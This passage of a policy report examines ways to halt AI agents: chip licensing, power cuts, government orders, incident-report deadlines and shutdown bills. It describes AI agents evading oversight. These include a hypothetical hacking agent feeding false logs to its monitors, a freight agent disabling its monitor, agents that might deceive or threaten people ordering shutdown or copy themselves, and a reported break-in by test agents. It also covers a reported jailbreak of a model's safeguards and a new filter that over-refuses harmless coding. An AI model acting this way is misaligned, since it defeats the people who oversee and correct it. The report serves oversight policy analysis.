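If the ticket agent's owner stops using cloud companies and buys the hardware instead, a control built into the chips would still apply. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes processors that stop working unless somebody keeps renewing their permission to run. He chose this design because an "off" signal may never reach a chip that is offline in an unknown location.

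Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks. A block generates a random number and sends it, probably through the chip's owner, to whoever authorises its use. If the authoriser approves, it uses a secret key to produce a licence valid only for that number. The number changes each time, so the owner can't reuse an old licence. The block checks the licence and adds to its usage allowance. This allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on and falls by one with each operation. When it runs out, the block stops doing some simple but essential job, such as adding numbers or routing data.

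The large number of blocks is meant to stop tampering by anyone with physical access to the chip, who would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up only about 0.5% of the area of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

Petrie doesn't settle who should hold the key, but he mentions national regulators and groups of countries that have signed an agreement. Whoever controls it could switch off a competitor's or another country's computers. A thief could issue unlimited licences, and destroying every copy of the key would permanently disable the chips. Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to approve each use, having different keys for different batches of chips, and keeping backups in several places.

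Nvidia opposes building kill switches into chips. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in August 2025 that they would be a gift to hackers and hostile actors and would damage trust in American technology. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda that favours building an off-switch for AI, raises the worry that a misaligned AI might use it to shut down other AI systems. Petrie's safeguards make the key less likely to be stolen, but they don't help if its rightful holders abuse it. Requiring several parties to agree would help prevent such abuse only if their interests differ.

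Even a secure version would be a poor way to stop the ticket agent. Petrie suggests that licences might last for days, so that a broken connection doesn't shut down legitimate users. After the authoriser refused to renew, the agent could go on spending other people's money until the current licence ran out. The licence covers the whole chip, so every other program on it would stop too. The owner could also use older chips that have no security blocks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes Petrie's warning that new chips take years to design and make, and longer to replace the old ones. Licensed chips make more sense against a large stock of stolen or smuggled processors, which is the main threat Petrie had in mind.

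The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, also targets smuggling. It would require a way to check that exported AI chips have not gone somewhere forbidden, but a location check cannot switch anything off. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) notes that the Commerce Department could choose among several methods, including inspections and signals from the chip. She objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections, which would give smugglers time to move the evidence, and that it allows a year after enactment before the first requirements apply.

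The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Nvidia's representatives had told Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, that the company could track its chips. Foster is the only source for this, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

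The bill is one of three on chip security that might become part of the annual defence bill. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill by mid-October. In mid-November negotiators were still discussing the Chip Security Act, and Rehman expected the final text in December.

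### Cutting the electricity

Colgan and colleagues examine the usual last resort, pulling the plug. They conclude that if the US government decided tomorrow that it had to stop an out-of-control AI system this way, neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do it fast enough.

They deliberately consider a moderately dangerous system on hardware that somebody can identify, because officials might ignore the legal obstacles in an emergency that threatened civilisation. In their example, a mid-sized firm adapts a licensed model for commercial hacking work and runs it in a shared data centre. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. It gives the firm false logs, so the firm's own monitoring shows nothing. The developer has no control over the adapted agent, and nobody has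 a full list of the logins it has created.

Officials would have to find the right building and have a legal basis for ordering a utility to cut its power. Colgan and colleagues find several legal and institutional uncertainties about that legal basis. If the firms involved won't act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go through the courts, which takes time. Disconnecting the building may also achieve nothing, because data centres have their own backup power. In two recent events, it kept them running after they lost their connection to the grid.

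Officials could instead try cutting the building's internet connections, but these may run through many private companies, and missing a single connection would leave the agent online. Ordering the data centre's operator to shut down the servers is more precise than either measure, provided the operator can be reached and is willing to obey.

Colgan and colleagues warn that a capable agent might deceive or threaten the people who would order a shutdown, or break into the systems that would carry it out. They also accept that cutting power is unlikely to work on an agent that can copy itself to other computers faster than anyone can find it and issue an order. They think current policy proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop an AI system and neglect how to carry out the decision.

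While the ticket agent's servers were in a shared data centre, cutting the power would make no sense, because the host could switch off the agent's few machines without affecting other customers. If the owner has moved the agent to a house, cutting the electricity there might work, but someone would have to find the house first.

### Once copies are public

The ticket agent's model stays available after the agent stops. Its owner, or anyone else who downloaded the files, can keep a copy and start again. Libraries such as Hugging Face can remove a dangerous model, which makes it harder for new users to find, but anyone who has a copy can put it back online under another name.

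Hosts could refuse to run the model, an option Heim and colleagues list for unlicensed models. But the host would have to know which model a customer was running, and the basic data it collects probably wouldn't show that. Gatekeepers can act without knowing the model. A ticket site, for example, can block stolen logins whatever model is using them, so gatekeepers are more useful against open-weight models than their narrow reach would suggest.

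These measures work better on large models than on small ones. The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware that most people rent, so a host can still intervene. A small model can run on a home computer that no host controls, and nobody can force its user to install a safer version. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests testing how widely a model could spread before a working off-switch became infeasible, and doing so before release, while the developer can still withhold the files.

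## Halts ordered by governments

In June 2026 the US government used export-control rules to restrict a leading AI model, which led its developer, Anthropic, to withdraw it from all users. Anthropic had released the model on 9 June in two versions. Claude Fable 5, for the public, had strong safeguards against misuse, and Claude Mythos 5, for a small group of cyber-defenders, had fewer. On 12 June the government ordered the company to suspend access to both versions for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both versions from everyone.

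According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Its later post, *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026), traces the concern to Amazon researchers who had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same code. The government did not publish the directive, so most public information about its reasons comes from Anthropic.

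On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also refused harmless coding requests more often. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that the Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments.

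Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and that this directive did not meet that standard.

The order was prompted by worry about what people might do with the model, not by an agent misbehaving. Still, the episode shows that a government can get a model withdrawn within hours if its developer is within reach and obeys. Because officials used a power designed for something else, their order about foreigners also cut off Americans.

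### What officials learn, and when

In June, the government acted on a report by another company's researchers. In other cases, the government will probably depend on the developer to report what went wrong. Perez sets out the deadlines for these reports.

| Law | Usual deadline for a report | Shorter deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 15 days | 10 days after a death; 2 days for the most serious or widespread cases |
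| California's SB 53 | 15 days | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

These deadlines are long compared with how fast an agent acts. OpenAI learned on 20 July that its agents had probably broken into Hugging Face. A 15-day deadline from that date would have expired on 4 August, six days after the company shut down the last version of the model. New York's 72-hour deadline would have required a report by 23 July, before OpenAI had finished the shutdown but ten days after the break-in ended.

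An early report also achieves little if its recipient can't act on it. California's reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and New York's will go to an office in its Department of Financial Services. Neither law specifies what the recipient should do with the report or gives anyone the power to halt a model after receiving one. The reports are also exempt from public-records laws, so the hosts and websites that could block an agent may never see them.

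### Powers already in force

Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contain binding requirements to stop something. The requirements in the EU AI Act, one of Korea's two AI laws and Vietnam's AI law cover an AI system in operation. The other four cover a service or its use.

The EU's AI Act splits the authority to halt AI systems between deployers and two levels of government. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, lending and critical infrastructure. A deployer that has reason to think such a system presents a risk, even when used as instructed, must suspend it and inform the provider and the national authority. The authority can order the responsible company to correct, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules, within 15 working days at most, and must step in if the company doesn't.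 Recall can include disabling a system already in use. The Act also requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or similar control, but doesn't give any public authority the power to use it.

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model that agents run on. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

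The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them, so the deployer's duty to suspend may not apply yet. The proposal did not delay Article 93, which is also the more useful power against an agent outside the high-risk categories, such as one that buys groceries.

Chinese regulators can order a company to suspend a generative AI service if the company refuses to correct a violation or the circumstances are serious. Since July 2026, providers of human-like chat services must also limit or stop a service when they discover a major security threat in it. Perez notes that China built these rules to control information, and that regulators usually order a suspension only after warnings, public criticism and a deadline for corrections. These steps may work against a chatbot that keeps producing banned content, but they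 would be slow to stop an agent that is emptying bank accounts.

In Korea, the head of any central government agency can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. Vietnamese agencies can require a company to suspend or recall a system after a serious incident.

The United States has no comparable law. An executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary government access to new models before release, and stated that nothing in that scheme authorised compulsory licensing. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 that month at the government's request.

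### California's vetoed shutdown duty

SB 1047, a bill that California's legislature passed in 2024 but that did not become law, would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. A full shutdown would have covered the model, any training in progress, and every modified version under the developer's control. Developers would also have had to write down in advance when they would carry out a shutdown, and to consider whether it might disrupt critical infrastructure. Some operators of large computing clusters would have needed a similar shutdown capability.

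The bill would have ensured that an off-switch existed, but it would not have given any official the power to order its use in an emergency. It also excluded copies that the developer no longer controlled, so it would have done little about an open-weight model after release.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. According to the R Street Institute, a think tank critical of such regulation, he argued that rules should rest on "empirical evidence and science" and objected to applying strict standards to even a system's most basic functions, wherever people used it. The same day, he signed a law expanding the state's work on the threats generative AI poses to critical infrastructure (Governor of California, 2024).

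The objection is partly reasonable, because a very large model that summarises recipes is less dangerous than a small one that operates a water pump. But requiring developers to be able to stop a model is much less burdensome than requiring them to stop it, and they have to build the means to withdraw a model before they see how customers use it. Chen (2026), in *California governor wants to implement a kill switch for frontier AI models*, reports that Newsom's September 2026 executive order calls for an expert panel to develop new AI safety measures.

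### An order under the AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, would require companies to keep the ability to stop a model from running, cut off individual users and shut the system down. It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order companies to use that ability. According to Perez, no earlier American proposal would have let officials halt a system that was already running.

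Suppose a freight company routes its lorries with an agent that runs on a model a large developer sells access to. The agent disables the program that monitors it and keeps sending lorries to the wrong ports. The bill covers the developer if creating the system took more than $100 million of computing power at market prices and the developer earned at least $500 million from it the year before. The bill doesn't cover the freight company, because the company sells no AI.

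The Secretary must first determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. Unintended conduct qualifies if it kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. The agent has done neither, but sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding an action from a monitoring system and loss of control also qualify, however little harm they cause. The bill lists subverting a monitor as one example of loss of control.

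After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary issues an order at noon on Monday. The order must be proportionate, so it might suspend only the freight company's account. The developer must comply as soon as practicable, preserve the model's files and records, warn affected users where it can, and confirm that it has carried out the order. Officials then verify compliance, for example by inspecting the site. Defying the order could cost the developer up to $20 million a day.

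If the developer thinks the order is mistaken, it has until noon on Wednesday to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary has five days to decide, and silence counts as a refusal. The developer could therefore wait a week for its first answer, which would come from the official who gave the order. It can also petition a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the court's decision.

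The bill doesn't specify when the order expires or what the developer must do to restore service. The Secretary could leave a suspension in place for months without giving any new reason.

The order would also not cover the freight company's own program, which is part of the agent and may still have instructions waiting to go out. The bill gives the Secretary no authority over that company or over an independent cloud host running the program.

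The bill would probably not have covered the incident that helped prompt it. Tom's Hardware points out that it excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. But the bill's definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment, so a government lawyer could argue that the exemption ended when the agents reached the open internet. It would be better to clarify this in the bill before another break-in happens.

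At the end of November, Representative Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill has one Republican co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran.

The FRONTIER Act, another bipartisan bill, covers oversight of leading AI developers. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing new requirements for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. A November outline from one of its sponsors would instead let states keep stricter laws, but no bill text had followed. Lieu says he would reject a bill that stops states from going beyond the federal standard.

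### What limits a government order needs

The bill's supporters argue that companies' promises aren't enough. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, says in Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) that no law guarantees that developers of the most powerful models can shut them down. Perez's incident study offers some support for this argument, since companies often left harmful systems running when nobody could compel a shutdown.

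Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that it remains dangerously unclear who would use such a power, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. The bill is clear about who would use the power and reasonably clear about what it would shut off, but it is weakest on when its use would be justified. It defines loss of control to include any system that pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend. Taken literally, this definition covers even the AI agent that was shopping for cheesecake and bought a plane ticket.

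Vague conditions for ordering a halt matter more when a politician decides whether they have been met. The president can fire the Secretary of Homeland Security, and an administration could use a minor incident to punish a company it disliked or to help a competitor. The requirement to act proportionately, the report to Congress and the appeal to a court would make this harder. But a company that loses its main product for two months while it waits for a court may give in even if it would have won.

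Officials acting in good faith can still cause needless disruption. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises this concern for businesses that rely on frontier AI models. Perez gives an example from another industry. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government halted deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked the order because it treated every rig as being as dangerous as the one that had failed, but the government replaced it with another that had the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico despite the court ruling, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

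Perez therefore wants orders that are narrower but reach more companies. An oversight agency could issue them to avert serious, imminent harm, and could direct cloud hosts, services that host models, and operators of the gateways that carry an agent's requests to its tools. Each order would name the activity to stop, give reasons and limit the effect on other users. It would also specify the conditions for resuming and who could certify that the company had met them. The order would lapse after a short period unless the agency showed again that it was necessary. Affected companies would get a prompt review.

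Under these rules, officials in the Fable case would have had to put the Amazon report in writing, and Anthropic could have used a formal review to answer that weaker models did the same thing. The officials might not have been able to issue the order at all, because it is doubtful that harm was imminent.

In the freight example, the agency could have directed the cloud host to stop the agent's program while the developer suspended the account. This only works if the agency knows whom to call and in what order, so Perez would require an interruption plan before deployment. The plan would bind every company whose help the agency would need to halt the agent. Each company would also have to check that a stop order was genuine, since a forged one could shut down a healthy service.

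Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, has proposed registration as an alternative. A government could make continued use of an agent unlawful by suspending a registration, without controlling the machines itself. This would work best on companies that want to trade openly and worst on owners who never registered. Perez points out that Hadfield's proposal sets no time limit on a suspension, so it shares one of the Kill Switch Act's main faults.

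### Grounding an aircraft

Aviation regulators have more experience halting a product that thousands of people depend on. After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, China grounded the model on the 11th, European regulators on the 12th, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on the 13th. The FAA's order took effect immediately, before anyone had established the cause, although aircraft already in the air could continue to their next planned landing.

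The grounding lasted until November 2020. By then the FAA had specified the repairs each aircraft needed before flying again, and the return to service also involved new pilot training. The original order had no expiry date, which suggests that a time limit isn't the only way to prevent an endless halt. It mattered more that a regulator with its own engineers had to say what would make the aircraft safe, and that Boeing could then make those changes.

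Fable's return followed a similar course, with a fix, government testing and staged access, but the parties improvised the process. It is also harder to show that a problem has been fixed in an AI model. An airline can show that it has installed new flight software, but Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to attempts to get around its safeguards. A regulator that demanded proof of complete safety would probably never let a model back into service, so the conditions for return would have to specify how much remaining risk is acceptable.

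### Agents across borders

A government can give orders only to companies within its jurisdiction. The June directive worked worldwide because Anthropic is American. If an agent uses a Chinese open-weight model, runs on servers in Brazil and defrauds people in France, the French authorities would need help from abroad. Under China's rules, the authorities use technical measures against foreign services, which protects users in China but leaves the services running elsewhere.

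Voluntary cooperation can work. When the Conficker computer worm spread in 2008, software companies, internet registries and service providers worked together to contain it. But Perez quotes a participant who said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

International proposals mostly concern what AI systems should never do. In 2024, Chinese and Western scientists in the International Dialogues on AI Safety agreed that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. A public call in September 2025 urged governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. Britain, which had no binding AI statute as of July 2026, wants to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of incidents and independent checks. A shared list of forbidden behaviour would help governments agree on when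 to halt an agent, but they would still need a way to get an order carried out in another country.

Public opinion is only an indirect guide. Klaassen and Frazier cite a September 2026 Politico poll of US adults in which six in ten saw at least a moderate risk that AI will "someday destroy humanity", and half said development should be paused. Someone can support a pause in development without wanting the Secretary of Homeland Security to be able to shut down an agent that a company already uses.
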